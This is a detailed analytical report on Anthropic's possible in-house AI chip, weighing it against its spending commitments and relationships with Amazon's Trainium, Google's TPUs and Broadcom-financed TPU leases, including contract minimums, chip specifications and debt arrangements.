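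Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives it a reason to want an Anthropic chip to succeed, although its shares are non-voting and give it no vote on whether Anthropic builds one. AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call*). If Anthropic's business were as profitable as the rest of AWS, the minimum of $11 billion a year would earn Amazon about $4.3 billion a year in operating profit. A rise of 1.5 per cent in Anthropic's share price adds as much to the value of Amazon's shares and notes. That gain would come only once and would be unrealised until Amazon sold, but it means that Amazon could lose some Trainium business to a successful Anthropic chip and still be better off overall.

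### How Anthropic already shapes Trainium

Anthropic influences Trainium's design. According to Amazon, Anthropic shares with Annapurna Labs what it learns from training Claude. Engineers from the two companies talk almost every day about topics ranging from fine-tuning code to the architecture of the next Trainium generation.

Much of the fine-tuning involves kernels, the hand-written routines that control a chip's circuits most directly. In November 2024, when Anthropic named AWS its primary training partner, it wrote that its engineers were writing kernels for Trainium and contributing to Neuron, Amazon's software for the chip. People who write kernels are among the first to learn where a chip wastes time. If the chip's calculating circuits often sit idle because data arrives too slowly, these engineers can measure the delay, and Annapurna can widen the data path in the next design.

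Amazon built Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly half a million Trainium2 chips, for Anthropic, which uses it to train Claude and serve customers. Amazon says it was the largest AI cluster in the world at its launch. Constellation Research gives Rainier more than a million chips, but that appears to be Anthropic's figure for all the Trainium2 chips it was using in April 2026.

In September 2025, while Amazon was still building much of this capacity, SemiAnalysis's *Amazon’s AI Resurgence* (Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) made the stronger claim that Trainium2 was "converging toward an Anthropic custom-silicon program". In SemiAnalysis's view, Anthropic was using Annapurna much as other companies use a hired chip designer, and only Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a comparable chance to develop its models and chips together.

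Their argument rested on Trainium2's high memory bandwidth relative to its computing speed. On paper, Nvidia's GB200 could do 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second and Trainium2 only 667 trillion, but the gap in memory bandwidth was smaller, at 8 terabytes a second against 2.9. Trainium2 could therefore fetch about a third more data per operation than the GB200. This suited Anthropic, which was investing heavily in reinforcement learning, where memory bandwidth often limits speed.

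Trainium2 had 36 per cent of the GB200's memory bandwidth, so it was the better buy for memory-limited work if it cost less than 36 per cent as much to own and run. Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that Trainium2 did offer more bandwidth for the money, although training calculations still cost much less on Nvidia's chips. By the published specifications, Project Rainier's half a million chips had the bandwidth of about 181,000 GB200s but the computing power of only about 133,000.

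The claim about Anthropic's influence is more convincing for later chips than for Trainium2. Amazon announced Trainium2 in November 2023, two months after its first investment in Anthropic, and by then Annapurna must have settled most of the architecture. Anthropic could still influence the software and the way Amazon connected the chips. Ontiveros and colleagues thought Anthropic had been heavily involved in a new rack design for 2026, which uses switches to link every chip in the rack to every other. Trainium4 is the first generation that Annapurna could have designed from the start with several years' experience of Claude.

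### The chips Anthropic would have to beat

An in-house chip has to run Claude more cheaply or faster than Trainium, since Anthropic can buy Trainium anyway. This has become harder since 2025. Xie and colleagues reported in December 2026 that Trainium3 delivered more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's benchmark for running language models. Such results depend on the price testers assume for each chip, and the rate Amazon charges Anthropic is private, so Anthropic's own comparison could favor Trainium more or less than the benchmark does.

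At its annual re:Invent conference in early December, AWS introduced a companion to Trainium3 for customers who want very fast replies. Answering a request has two phases. During prefill, the hardware processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps its calculating circuits busy. During decode, it generates the reply one token at a time, and memory speed is usually the limit. The new system uses an ordinary Trainium3 for prefill and a second chip with fast built-in memory (SRAM) for decode, according to Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*.

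Amazon demonstrated the system, called Trainium3SR, with its Ergo model. Ergo produced 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the combined system. If each of Ergo's 55 billion active parameters takes one byte, reading them all for every token would require 22 terabytes a second at the lower speed and 121 at the higher. No single accelerator with conventional memory comes close to 121 terabytes a second, so Amazon must have spread the work over many chips, produced several tokens from each reading of the parameters, or both.

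These are peak speeds, which do not measure the cost per token. SRAM takes up a lot of chip space, so a large model needs many of these chips, and the fastest service may be too expensive for most requests. AWS has so far released Trainium3SR only as a limited preview, with more capacity to follow over the next few months.

| Chip | Status in December 2026 | Published performance |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | In use; more than one million at Anthropic in April 2026 | 667 trillion 16-bit operations and 2.9 terabytes of memory traffic a second |
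| Trainium3 | In use | More performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 on InferenceX; 400 tokens a second with Ergo |
| Trainium3 with Trainium3SR | Limited preview | Up to 2,200 tokens a second with Ergo |
| Trainium4 | Launch planned for 2027 | Target of at least six times Trainium3's processing performance, which Amazon says it has exceeded |

Anthropic's chip will have to compete with whatever Amazon sells in 2028 or 2029. By then Trainium4 should have been on the market for a year or more, and its successor may be close. A first chip that only matched Trainium3 would have about a sixth of Amazon's target processing performance for Trainium4. It could still be worth making if it were cheap enough, or if it used more of its capacity when running Claude. But Anthropic wants its chip to make Claude faster, and Amazon already has a product for that, about two years before Anthropic could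 have its own.

Amazon also has the advantage of scale. Jassy told investors in October that AWS was installing an AI accelerator, counting Nvidia's, about every 14 seconds, which is more than two million a year. According to the most detailed rumour about Anthropic's chip, the first run would be about 200,000, as many accelerators as AWS installs in just over a month.

### What a chip of its own would add

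Anthropic can advise on Trainium's design, but Amazon makes the final decisions. Amazon says more than 100,000 customers use the chip, and Annapurna has to consider their needs too. If Anthropic found that Claude ran well with an unusual number format that let the chip fetch a quarter less data, Annapurna might reasonably refuse to use chip space for circuits that only one customer would use, while a design team at Anthropic could include them.

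If Anthropic designed its own chip, it would also keep the benefit of its engineers' work to itself. Amazon wrote in April that Anthropic's feedback on Trainium also helps other AWS customers. One of them is OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, which has committed to about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity from 2027, according to Amazon (2026). When Anthropic's engineers help Annapurna remove a bottleneck, they may now be making ChatGPT cheaper to run. They also have to consider how much to tell Amazon, which is also a competitor, about future versions of Claude.

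Ontiveros and colleagues made their judgement when Anthropic was the only large outside user of Trainium and its needs exceeded those of Amazon's own services. OpenAI's arrival weakens the idea that Trainium is turning into Anthropic's custom chip, and makes an in-house project easier to understand. Anthropic probably had the most influence over Trainium when Amazon had no other customer of that size, and it is likely to get less of what it asks for as more large customers adopt the chip.

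A smaller gain would come from price. Amazon presumably profits from the Trainium capacity it rents to Anthropic, and Anthropic could keep part of that profit if it had its own chip. But the partners that make and house the chip would also need to make money.

### What it would put at risk

Access to Annapurna's plans is the most valuable thing Anthropic could lose. Anthropic's engineers currently discuss the architecture of future Trainium chips with the people who design them. Once Anthropic has a competing design, Amazon may want to withhold some of those plans, or insist that the people who hear them not work on Anthropic's own chip. Anthropic might have similar worries about sharing its plans with Amazon. Amazon is not known to have imposed any such restriction.

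Amazon would find it awkward to complain about Anthropic designing its own chips, because Amazon designs a rival to Nvidia's GPUs while also buying them in huge numbers, with plans to deploy more than a million starting in 2026. Nvidia still supplies it. Large technology companies often compete with their suppliers, and both sides usually tolerate this as long as the orders continue. Anthropic's payments to Amazon will continue until 2036, though its orders might not.

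The two projects will also compete for Anthropic's engineers. Few people can write fast kernels for an unfamiliar accelerator, and a new chip's designers need them early, when deciding which instructions to include. If Anthropic moved its best Trainium specialists to the new chip, the million or more Trainium chips it already uses could run less efficiently. Even a small loss across so many chips might cost more than the new chip saved in its first year.

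Anthropic also needs Amazon as a sales channel. According to EconoTimes, cloud companies' marketplaces, including AWS's, brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Amazon could use this to put pressure on Anthropic, but doing so would be expensive, because Amazon earns money when its customers use Claude on AWS and holds Anthropic shares and notes worth about $289 billion.

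### Amazon's remarks since August

Jassy made his comment about Trainium "for the next decade" more than three months before Anthropic confirmed its chip project, and he spoke to investors about Amazon's second-quarter results a few days before the confirmation, so neither can be a reply to it. On the investor call, he said there was a "real chance" that Amazon would sell Trainium for use outside AWS, as Chen reported in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (2026).

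Since 5 August, Amazon's executives have discussed chips mainly in relation to Amazon's own business. In September, DeSantis forecast more specialised accelerators, which could include one built around Claude. On the third-quarter call on 29 October, Jassy said that running on its own chips gives AWS "some structural cost advantages" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). He was explaining why Amazon owns its chips, but Anthropic could use the same argument for owning one.

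Jassy also predicted on that call that six to eight AI models could each handle at least 95 per cent of customers' work within two to three years, and that most customers would use several. Amazon evidently does not want AWS to depend on Claude, and Anthropic likewise wants to avoid depending on Trainium. None of these remarks is a response to Anthropic's announcement, and it is unclear whether Jassy, DeSantis or Matt Garman, who runs AWS, has responded elsewhere.

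### Selling Trainium outside AWS

By October, Amazon planned to offer Trainium outside AWS at the end of 2027. Jassy told investors about the plan and said that customers kept asking for this, as 鲍 reported in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026). The first chip on sale will be Trainium3, according to Xie and colleagues, who think that Amazon can undercut chip companies that have very high profit margins. Amazon has not disclosed the terms. Ehsan (2026), in *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies*, thought they might matter more than the date.

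Outside sales continue a change already under way. In April, Amazon put customers' total commitments for Trainium at more than $225 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), and Trainium3 was almost sold out. If that total included Anthropic's entire $110 billion minimum, Anthropic would account for just under half. Its share is probably lower, because part of the money will go to Graviton and other services. Anthropic is still the largest known customer by capacity, with up to five gigawatts compared with OpenAI's two.

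Anthropic matters less to AWS as a whole. By Sean's calculation, the minimum is about 19 per cent of the $578 billion that customers had promised AWS by the end of September. If it is spread evenly over ten years, each year's share equals about 6 per cent of AWS's annualised revenue. *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Jassy had said AWS's capacity was booked for 2026 and most of 2027. If demand remained that strong, Amazon could find other users for most of the capacity that Anthropic gave up.

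From the end of 2027, Amazon can also sell Trainium chips directly to companies with their own data centers and to governments that will not put their data in an American cloud. Anthropic would then be one large buyer among several, so its own chip would be less of a threat to Amazon, but Amazon would also have less reason to design Trainium around Claude.

Anthropic could become one of the outside buyers and put Trainium3 in some of the data centres it leases under Anthropic Direct. It would then avoid paying for Amazon's cloud service without having to design a chip. That would weaken the case for an in-house chip, depending on Amazon's price and whether the purchases counted towards the $110 billion minimum. They might not, because the minimum is for spending on AWS, and Annapurna now keeps separate accounts.

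## Google's TPUs: capacity rented through Google Cloud

In October 2025, Anthropic and Google announced a deal worth tens of billions of dollars under which Anthropic could use up to one million TPUs. They expected it to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. One gigawatt divided among a million chips would be one kilowatt per chip, including cooling and networking, compared with nearly 1.4 kilowatts per Nvidia GPU at the Colossus 1 site in Memphis. The actual power per chip could be higher, because the deal may involve fewer than a million chips and more than a gigawatt.

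In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Google and Broadcom had agreed to provide it with several more gigawatts of computing capacity from 2027, using the next generation of TPUs (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, called it the company's most significant computing commitment to date. Some of Anthropic's TPUs come through Broadcom, so the announcements don't show how much capacity it rents from Google Cloud. The dollar figures in the prospectus are a better measure.

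### A larger minimum than Amazon's

Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033. According to Sean, the commitment comes from a hosting agreement that the companies signed in March 2026 and amended as late as October. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic put the figure at $114.5 billion in the first version of its stock-market listing prospectus, filed on 26 October, and raised it by $6.8 billion in the next version a week later.

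Spread evenly, the Google minimum is about $16.5 billion a year, 50% more than the $11 billion a year Anthropic has promised Amazon, although Anthropic calls Amazon its primary cloud provider. At the hypothetical $5 billion per gigawatt per year used in the Amazon example, the Google minimum would pay for a little over three gigawatts and the Amazon minimum for about two.

The agreement is as hard to leave as Amazon's. According to Zinner, if Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments, and it can end the contract only for a serious breach that Google fails to fix. Anthropic's contract with Microsoft also lets it cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, but Zinner reports no similar right against Google. Neither Zinner nor Sean mentions any right to postpone payments. The adjustments may cover late delivery by Google, but their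 details are not public. If Anthropic moved work from rented TPUs to its own chip, its bill from Google would not fall below the minimum.

Anthropic accepted these terms partly because short-term capacity is expensive. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which Anthropic said cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. That spending was one of the main reasons for its $567 million operating loss that quarter. A long commitment gets Anthropic a lower price, but it takes the risk that better or cheaper chips, possibly its own, will appear before the contract ends.

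Anthropic has also agreed to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, with Google as one of several providers. It expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on how much capacity the providers deliver, how they deploy it, what it costs and whether they meet certain deployment conditions. This estimate is a forecast that Anthropic leaves out of its table of contractual obligations, so it can't simply be added to the $121.3 billion, which is a firm minimum.

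An earlier press report put Anthropic's commitment to Google Cloud at $200 billion over five years, or $40 billion a year. That is more than twice the annual average under the disclosed minimum. Zinner could not determine whether the two figures cover the same agreements. The press figure may include some of the later TPU capacity, or spending above the minimum.

### Google's investment and its conditions

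Google had invested about $23 billion in Anthropic before the November listing and put in about $10 billion more during it, according to Lichtenberg. It now owns 13.4 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $147 billion at the listing price. Google's shares, like Amazon's, carry no vote, so it cannot use them to block or approve the chip project.

The current financing terms date from March 2026, the same month as the hosting agreement. Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares and offered up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Google also received an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the listing price. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026), any such purchase would reduce the $20 billion by the same amount. At least part of the $10 billion Google paid in November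 was therefore money it had already promised, and up to $10 billion remains available if Anthropic has not otherwise drawn on the offer.

| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum Anthropic must spend | $121.3 billion by July 2033 | $110.0 billion by April 2036 |
| Average per year | $16.5 billion | $11.0 billion |
| Invested in Anthropic, including at the listing | About $33 billion | About $18 billion |
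| Further financing on offer | Up to $10 billion | Up to $15 billion |
| Main conditions for that financing | Revenue targets; conditions in certain third-party computing agreements | Milestones for computing capacity under contracts with Amazon |
| Limit on ownership, which the investor can waive | 14.99 per cent | 12 per cent |

Rijo puts the funding that Google can tie to revenue targets at $30 billion, not $20 billion. The larger figure comes from the exhibits to the October filing. It may be the original offer, of which Google had already paid $10 billion by the time Anthropic wrote the prospectus. Amazon's offer shrank in the same way, from $20 billion to $15 billion. Google had invested enough before the listing for this explanation to be possible, but it is still a guess.

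The revenue targets apply to Anthropic's sales over the preceding twelve months. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded them, and Google may defer the money that depends on them. In the published contracts, Anthropic blacked out the targets, the price of each pod (a large group of linked chips) and several of the prices at which financing converts into shares. US rules let a company withhold details that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors. Rijo's list of the 33 exhibits includes financing agreements and a chip lease but no cloud-hosting contract with Google, so outsiders must rely on the prospectus's summary of that contract.

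Unlike Amazon's capacity milestones, a revenue target doesn't favour any particular chip. Revenue from running Claude counts equally whether Anthropic uses TPUs, Trainium or its own hardware, and a good in-house chip could help it reach the target sooner.

The other condition could favour TPUs indirectly. Zinner says only that it involves conditions under "certain third-party compute agreements", which might well be agreements to house TPUs in other companies' data centres. If so, Anthropic might have to go ahead with some TPU projects to receive part of Google's money. No published account of the terms mentions a requirement to prefer TPUs over other accelerators or a ban on designing a competing chip.

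The $10 billion that Google may still have to offer is also small for Anthropic now, since Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at the end of September were more than thirteen times that amount. Google's funding probably mattered more earlier in 2026, when Anthropic was signing its largest contracts and had not yet raised money from the public.

### Why TPUs suit Claude

The core of a TPU is a grid of small calculating circuits called a systolic array. Each circuit holds one parameter of the model. It multiplies each number that arrives from the neighbouring circuit by that parameter, adds the result to a running total, and passes on both the number and the total. In a grid of 256 by 256 circuits, the chip fetches a number from memory once and uses it in 256 multiplications, which saves time and electricity. The design works best when the chip processes many pieces of text together,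 because a single request leaves most of the grid idle.

Google was starting to offer Ironwood, its seventh TPU generation, when it signed the October 2025 deal. An Ironwood chip can do about 2,300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, has 192 gigabytes of memory and reads that memory at about 7.4 terabytes a second. It can read about as much data per operation as Nvidia's GB200, while Trainium2 can read about a third more. But each Ironwood chip has about two and a half times Trainium2's memory bandwidth, so Anthropic needs fewer of them for the same bandwidth-limited job.

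Ironwood's more distinctive advantage is the number of chips Google can link together. One pod can contain up to 9,216 chips, with about 1.8 million gigabytes of memory in total. Six chips could hold a model the size of Amazon's Ergo at one byte per parameter, so a full pod could hold 1,536 copies. In training, thousands of chips can combine their corrections over the pod's own fast links instead of an ordinary data-centre network. Google connects blocks of chips with optical switches, which use mirrors to redirect light from one fibre to another, so operators can route traffic around a faulty block.

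Google has since divided the next generation into the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, says both offer substantially better performance for the price than earlier TPUs. The division suits Anthropic, which says it can send work to different hardware according to price and performance (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement*, 2026). It could train a model on the 8t and serve it to customers on the 8i without writing code for a different family of chips.

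Anthropic also had experience with TPUs, having trained and run Claude on them for years before the October 2025 deal. By then it had done much of the costly work of adapting its software. James Bradbury, who leads its compute team, previously worked at Google and helped create JAX, a framework widely used for programming TPUs. A new chip from Anthropic would start without any of this software.

### A chip designed first for Gemini

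Google develops TPUs alongside its own Gemini models. In October 2026, Kurian described Google's chips, models and software as "all designed to work together". Anthropic can therefore expect to rent a very good chip, but its needs come second when Google decides what to optimize the chip for.

Anthropic still has some influence. A customer with access to up to a million chips can ask for changes, and its engineers find problems that smaller customers would never encounter. After a compiler fault affected Claude's answers in 2025, Anthropic worked with Google's compiler team on a fix. But fixing software for an existing chip is much easier than changing the architecture of one due in two years. Google is not known to have given Anthropic the kind of access to future designs that Anthropic has at Annapurna.

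For much of the chip this makes little difference. Gemini and Claude are both large language models, and both benefit from faster memory, better links and more efficient matrix calculations. Google also has more reason than most chip companies to get these right, because its own products depend on TPUs. The disadvantage appears when the two models need different hardware. Suppose that Claude ran best with 96 gigabytes more memory on each chip, and Gemini gained nothing from it. At a hypothetical $10 a gigabyte, the extra memory would cost almost $1 billion for every million chips. Google would have little reason to add it to TPUs intended for Gemini, and a separate version for Anthropic would have its own design costs.

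Asking for such a change could also be awkward, because Anthropic might have to tell a competitor how it planned to build its next models in order to explain why Claude needed more memory. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may learn things about its operations that help their competing efforts, and that they may put their own computing needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such partnerships when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios in November that they create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

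The firm commitment gives Anthropic some protection, since Google is paid only for the capacity it supplies. Google still has many choices within a contract of more than seven years. For example, it could give Gemini the first chips of each new generation and fill more of Anthropic's order with older ones. Whether the contract prevents this is not public.

Control over design is a stronger reason for Anthropic to build its own chip when the alternative is Google's TPU than when it is Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic already has a say in Trainium's design and might lose some of it by competing with Annapurna. It appears to have much less influence over the TPU's architecture, so it has less to lose by competing with Google. With its own chip, Anthropic could choose the memory, number formats and links to suit Claude, and keep its plans for future models from Google.

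But the TPU also sets a high standard for Anthropic's chip. Google has released about one TPU generation a year since 2023, and at that pace it will be on its tenth or eleventh when Anthropic's chip is likely to be ready, in late 2028 or 2029. Amir Salek, whom Anthropic hired to lead its chip team, delivered the first seven TPU generations, and his team's first design will have to compete with later ones. Specialisation alone may not be enough, because Google already makes a separate chip for inference. Anthropic's best chance is to find savings that depend on knowing Claude in detail, such as storing particular parameters in fewer bits than Google's circuits support.

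The project could also help Anthropic negotiate with Google before a chip exists. Anthropic has already agreed to use a great deal of TPU capacity, but its payments for 2028 to 2031 still depend partly on price and deployment. If Google believes Anthropic could soon make a good chip of its own, it has more reason to offer attractive prices, early deliveries or a greater say in future TPUs. Anthropic would have much less leverage if the design fell badly behind schedule.

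### Selling TPUs to other companies

Google used to offer TPUs to outside customers only through its own cloud. It now also supplies complete TPU systems for customers' data centres. 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), which covers the October earnings call, mentions this change in its headline. Kurian told investors on the call that Google had more than 100 significant TPU customers, with strong demand from AI laboratories, financial companies and other large businesses. Google has also agreed to offer TPU systems through Oracle and Crux AI, an AI infrastructure provider.

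Kurian stressed that Google sells "much more than just a chip". A TPU system includes compilers and other software as well as the processors and their optical network. Selling the whole system makes TPUs easier for newcomers to adopt and gives Google more to charge for. Anthropic would have to buy or build similar software and networking for its own chip, since an accelerator without a good compiler or fast links is of little use for a model the size of Claude.

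Google also uses its credit to open up new sites for TPUs. By July 2026 it had guaranteed up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it does not own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September, according to *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026). Developers usually borrow to build data centres, and lenders worry that a young AI company may be unable to keep paying rent for the next ten or fifteen years. If Google promises to pay when the tenant cannot, the developer can borrow more cheaply and the site can open with TPUs inside. But if the tenant fails, Google could be left with both unsold chips and the rent.

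These efforts reduce Google's dependence on Anthropic, though probably by less than one would expect from the number of customers. If 100 other companies each spent $100 million a year on TPUs, the $10 billion total would be well below the $16.5 billion a year that Anthropic has guaranteed. Kurian did not break down TPU revenue by customer, and a few very large buyers could account for most of it.

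Anthropic also matters more to Google Cloud than to AWS. Google Cloud had sales of $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $123 billion at an annual rate, and Anthropic's average minimum equals 13 per cent of that, compared with about 6 per cent at AWS. Customers' total commitments to Google Cloud had passed $500 billion by July, according to 东方财富网's *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价* (2026), so Anthropic's minimum could account for almost a quarter of them. That share should fall if Google signs more customers, unless Anthropic keeps enlarging its contract at the same pace.

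Google would also need a larger percentage rise in the value of its Anthropic stake than Amazon would to make up for lost business. Google Cloud's operating profit in the third quarter was $11.1 billion, or 36 per cent of sales. At that margin, the guaranteed payments would earn Google about $6 billion a year, equal to a 4 per cent rise in the value of its Anthropic shares. For Amazon the equivalent rise is only 1.5 per cent, because its shares and notes are worth more and its contract is smaller. Google would also have to consider how a cheaper, faster Claude might harm Gemini.

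Google, however, is better placed to use any TPUs that Anthropic leaves idle, because it has its own large AI models to train and run and other customers who want more capacity. Its greatest risk is a general fall in demand for AI computing, which would leave it with unwanted TPUs whether or not Anthropic had its own chips. While TPUs remain scarce, losing some of Anthropic's later orders might even make it easier for Google to supply Gemini.

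### Google since the August announcement

Google agreed to the October 2025 and April 2026 deals, and gave most of its lease guarantees, before Anthropic confirmed its chip project on 5 August. Kurian made his remarks after that, in late October, but he was promoting TPUs to investors, and Haranas's account contains nothing about Anthropic's chip. It is not known whether Kurian, Alphabet's chief executive Sundar Pichai or the leaders of Google's chip team have commented on the chip elsewhere.

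Google's dealings with Anthropic since August offer a little more evidence. The companies amended their hosting agreement in October, at least two months after Google learned of the chip project, and Anthropic's disclosed minimum rose by $6.8 billion between the two versions of the prospectus. In November, Google used its option to buy Anthropic shares. In doing so it was partly paying early money it had already promised, but it could have let the option lapse. Google evidently did not see the chip as a reason to stop investing in Anthropic or to limit its supply of TPUs, at least while the project was a small team without a finished design.

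## TPUs leased through Broadcom for Anthropic's own data centres

Besides renting TPUs from Google Cloud, Anthropic leases them under an agreement it announced with Google and Broadcom in April 2026. It puts the leased chips in data centres that other companies build and run for it alone. Anthropic did not give the exact capacity but said that most of the hardware would be in the United States. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs biggest compute deal yet with Google and Broadcom* (2026) put the capacity at about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027. Capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* reports the same figure from Broadcom's April filing with American regulators.

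Five months later Broadcom expected much more. On 2 September its chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that Anthropic would deploy one gigawatt of Ironwood TPUs in 2026, another five gigawatts of the newer TPU 8i in 2027 and ten more gigawatts in 2028, according to Statementdog's transcript, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. The 8i is Google's inference chip, so most of this hardware would be used for inference, which is probably also what Anthropic's own chip will be designed for.

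### Who designs, owns and houses the chips

According to Tom's Hardware, Google and Broadcom divide the design work as they do for Google's own TPUs, and TSMC manufactures the chips. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* reported in April that Broadcom's long-term supply agreement with Google is separate from the Anthropic deal. Broadcom will therefore keep supplying TPUs whatever Anthropic decides.

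Once the chips leave the factory, more companies become involved. The table shows the arrangement for the first gigawatt.

| Role | Company |
|---|---|
| Designs the TPU and its software | Google |
| Prepares the design for manufacture and supplies the racks | Broadcom |
| Manufactures the chips | TSMC |
| Lends the money for the racks | Funds managed by Apollo, with Blackstone and several banks |
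| Owns the racks and leases them to Anthropic | AI XPV Platform |
| Guarantees most of the debt on the racks | Broadcom |
| Build and own the data centres | TeraWulf, Cipher, Hut 8 and other developers |
| Rents the data centres and provides them to Anthropic | Fluidstack |
| Guarantees part of Fluidstack's rent | Google |

Anthropic owns neither the chips nor the buildings. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

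### How outside lenders pay for the racks

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors financed the first batch of racks, which draws a little over one gigawatt. In June, Apollo's funds and the other lenders committed $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company set up for these transactions. It uses the loans to buy the racks, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the rent. The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so if Anthropic stopped paying early on, they would have equipment to seize for most of what they had lent.

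The lenders take different levels of risk. A $6 billion portion of the debt pays one percentage point more than US government bonds, and a $24 billion portion pays 5.75 per cent. The lenders of the last $4.5 billion receive 8.5 per cent because they have no guarantee from Broadcom and are repaid only after the others.

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. For example, if AI XPV still owed the guaranteed lenders $20 billion and the racks sold for $12 billion, Broadcom would pay the remaining $8 billion, and the unguaranteed lenders would get nothing from the sale. Broadcom's reported maximum liability is $29 billion.

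Broadcom's guarantee makes the chips cheaper for Anthropic, whose rent has to cover the interest. At 8.5 per cent instead of 5.75, the $24 billion portion would cost another $660 million a year in interest. Epoch AI treats this difference as an upper limit on the guarantee's value, because the lenders of that portion also have the advantage of being repaid first.

Broadcom wants to repeat the arrangement on a far larger scale. Its chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, told investors that the platform should finance more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028. Thuener would not promise a similar guarantee for every batch and said Broadcom would decide case by case. Bloomberg reported in August that Broadcom was seeking more than $60 billion in debt to fund chips for Anthropic (cited in Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*).

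### Paying the rent with notes

Broadcom has also offered Anthropic credit of its own. Under a contract that took effect on 31 March 2026, it will accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are written promises to pay later, in place of rent. According to Rijo, the contract applies to the quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom under an equipment lease, and Anthropic can never draw the money as cash. For example, Anthropic could cover a $1 billion quarterly fee by issuing a $1 billion note.

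Notes that Anthropic issues in normal conditions carry 9 per cent annual interest, and those it issues during what the contract calls a Breach Period carry 13 per cent. Anthropic adds the interest to the principal every quarter instead of paying it in cash, so later interest is calculated on the larger sum. A $1 billion note at 9 per cent grows by $22.5 million in the first quarter and by $23.0 million in the second.

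| Time since issue | Owed at 9 per cent | Owed at 13 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.093 billion | $1.136 billion |
| 2 years | $1.195 billion | $1.292 billion |
| 3 years | $1.306 billion | $1.468 billion |
| 4 years | $1.428 billion | $1.668 billion |
| 5 years | $1.561 billion | $1.896 billion |

After five years, Anthropic would owe $561 million in interest on the 9 per cent note, including $111 million in interest on earlier interest. If it issued the full $42 billion at that rate and left it unpaid for five years, the debt would reach about $65.5 billion.

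The notes are an expensive way to borrow, since even the unguaranteed lenders to AI XPV accepted 8.5 per cent. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments in September were about three times the full $42 billion, and it said in its prospectus that it did not expect to sell any notes before its stock-market listing, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story republished by KSL. The notes look more like a reserve for a bad year than a normal way to pay rent. They can convert into Anthropic shares, and Broadcom can name another company to provide the finance.

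The reserve could be hard to use in a crisis. Certain defaults would make a large part of Anthropic's lease payments due immediately, and Anthropic could then use the notes for only some of those payments. Anthropic has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

### Anthropic Direct and the $125.2 billion lease

The leased TPUs are part of Anthropic Direct, the programme under which Anthropic bypasses cloud companies. Its strategy, in the prospectus's words, is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". It makes sense to commit to the buildings first because they and their power connections take a long time to arrange, while chips improve every year.

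Forlini reports that Anthropic expects Direct to take a growing share of its computing investments and to reduce its dependence on competitors. At the TPU sites, Direct reduces dependence on Google's cloud more than on Google itself, which still designs the chips, maintains their software and guarantees rent on the buildings.

Fluidstack, which develops and runs data centres, is renting five sites for Anthropic. They will supply computing equipment with 1.43 gigawatts in total, with the smallest site, Abernathy, supplying 168 megawatts and the largest, Meridian Arc, 430. Augment reported in June that the leased TPUs would go to New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. The developers' project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build the five sites, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. The first gigawatt of racks took $34.5 billion of debt, so the chips account for roughly three-quarters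 of the combined borrowing per gigawatt.

The prospectus puts the rent under a five-year lease at $125.2 billion, excluding interest. Forlini describes this as what Anthropic will pay the partners that supply its sites, power and computing, which could mean that it includes the buildings. KSL describes it more narrowly as a lease of TPU capacity. KSL is probably right, because Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom last five years, while Fluidstack's first lease at Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, lasts ten, and some of Anthropic's power and data-centre contracts last 20.

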